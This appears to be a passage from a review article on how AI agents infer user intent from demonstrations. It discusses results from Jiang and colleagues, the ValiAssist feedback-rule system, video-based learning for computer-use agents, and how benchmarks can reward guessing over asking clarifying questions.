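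To test whether the descriptions were useful, Jiang and colleagues had the smaller model GPT-5 mini turn them into skills. The benchmark contains 20 families of related tasks. For each family, the model received one successful demonstration and then attempted other tasks from the same family:

| Source of the skill | New tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No skill | 8.57% |
| Written by experts | 10.00% |
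| Best simpler use of the demonstration | 14.29% |
| Description of goals and steps | 18.57% |

The abstract reports this as a 30% improvement over the best alternative, which is correct in relative terms. The percentages all fit a test with 70 tasks. If so, the improvement was from 10 tasks to 13, which is too small a difference to be confident about. Skills written by experts did worse than those made from demonstrations, which seems odd because the experts presumably knew what the tasks required. Perhaps GPT-5 mini had trouble following the experts' instructions.

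### What to change, but not when

The most direct evidence about recovering a user's intent comes from *ValiAssist*, which learns from an instructor's corrections to feedback on students' programs. Suppose an instructor adds an invitation to office hours to one student's feedback. She might want it to go to every student, to students whose programs don't run, or only to students with serious errors whose feedback doesn't mention office hours yet.

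ValiAssist writes its guess as a rule with a "when" part and a "then" part. GPT-4o proposes several rules. The system applies each one to the original feedback and ranks it by how closely the result matches the instructor's edit, and also favours rules that resemble ones she has already accepted. This works well for the "then" part. But all three readings of the office hours example would reproduce the edit perfectly, so the test can't distinguish between them.

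To find out how often the system guessed right, two of the researchers made 40 revisions and wrote down the purpose of each one. For each revision, they then took six other pieces of feedback and decided whether the same purpose called for changing each one, which gave 240 cases with a known answer. The system inferred its rules from the revisions, including any comments or requests to the AI that the researchers typed while revising, but it didn't see the written purposes.

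| | Rules inferred from revisions | Written purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions about where a change applies | 68% | 65% |
| Of the cases selected, share that needed a change | 72% | 61% |
| Of the cases that needed a change, share selected | 69% | 99% |

Going by the percentages, the inferred rules wrongly selected about 35 cases and missed about 40 that needed a change. When GPT-4o worked directly from the written purposes, it missed hardly any but wrongly selected about 80. Knowing the purpose wasn't enough, because the model also had to judge whether a particular program had, for example, "severe issues".

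The system was good at working out what to change but much worse at working out when to change it. The researchers read the inferred rules and rated their correctness at 4.17 out of 5 on average, but the rules were wrong about where to apply in nearly a third of the cases. When the system correctly selected a piece of feedback, its revisions averaged 4.73.

*ValiAssist* highlights the text that a rule matched in each student's program or feedback, so that the instructor can check the rule. If she sees a wrong match, she can mark the text as a counterexample or edit the rule's condition.

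Sixteen people with teaching experience used ValiAssist and a version in which they wrote rules as ordinary text. The finished feedback satisfied 91% of their own rules with ValiAssist and 57% with the text version. When the researchers gave them faulty rules to repair, the repaired rules were right in 77% of new cases with ValiAssist and 32% with the text version. People also reran their rules more often with ValiAssist, 49 times in total instead of 26, and edited them between runs.

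These results support showing people where a rule applies, though the two versions differed in several ways. The 91% measures agreement with the rules people wrote, so it doesn't show whether those rules captured what they meant. Five of the 16 people still preferred to start by describing a rule in words, and one worried that demonstrating encouraged them to think about individual cases.

### Task success is not the same as recovered intent

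The experiments differ in how much they left for the agent to infer:

| Study | How the test differed from the demonstration | How the agent learned the goal | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* | Same task, apart from a few mismatched details | Written request | A check of the slides, which accepted any reasonable change for vague requests |
| Li and colleagues | Same task, then changed values | Demonstration, then a prompt that named the changes | The participant was satisfied |
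| *UI-Mate* | Same task | Written request | A check of the final state |
| *Work2Skill* | Same task, then changed values and requirements | Written request | A score for the finished task |
| Jiang and colleagues, skill test | Another task from the same family | The new task | Task accuracy |
| *ValiAssist*, accuracy test | Other students' work | The revision, with any typed comments | Agreement with a purpose the researcher had written down |

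Only the last test compares a generalization with a detailed purpose that the system had to infer. In most of the others, an agent can succeed by using the recording as instructions.

In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents search YouTube for videos about a task. A model inferred the clicks and typing in each video and divided them into short segments. At each step, the agent could consult the one segment that seemed most useful. This raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points on a set of desktop tasks and 4.2 points on a set of web tasks. It also worked better than written tutorials or the videos' transcripts alone.

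The people in these videos had never met the user, so they couldn't have shown what she wanted. Their demonstrations still helped because they showed how the software works. A higher success rate after a demonstration therefore isn't evidence that an agent has inferred anyone's intentions.

None of these studies gives an agent the same recording with two different intentions behind it. In such a test, a user in Boston and a user in London might both enter 5 May as "05/05/2026", with nothing on the screen to show where they are. Each would then give the agent an invoice from 3 April. An agent that never asks which date order the user means would use the same order for both and be wrong for one of them. If the test included only the user in Boston, an agent that always puts the month first would get a perfect score.

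The studies also don't count confident wrong generalizations separately from other failures. The two slide tasks with copied details and ValiAssist's 35 or so wrong selections are the closest to such a count, but neither figure shows whether the system could have recognized its uncertainty. An agent that asks when unsure may score worse than one that always guesses. In the slide experiment, for instance, the model had to produce a plan and could not ask questions.

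Suppose there are 100 ambiguous recordings, and the most common reading is right for 80 of them. One agent always uses that reading. A more careful agent asks about 30 recordings, including 15 of the 20 where the common reading is wrong. The last agent asks every time:

| Agent | Questions | Errors without warning | Correct if nobody can answer | Correct if the user answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
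| Never asks | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Asks when unsure | 30 | 5 | 65 | 95 |
| Always asks | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The agent that never asks questions would rank first on a benchmark that has nobody to answer them. Most users would probably prefer the careful agent, which asks 30 questions and avoids 15 of the 20 errors.
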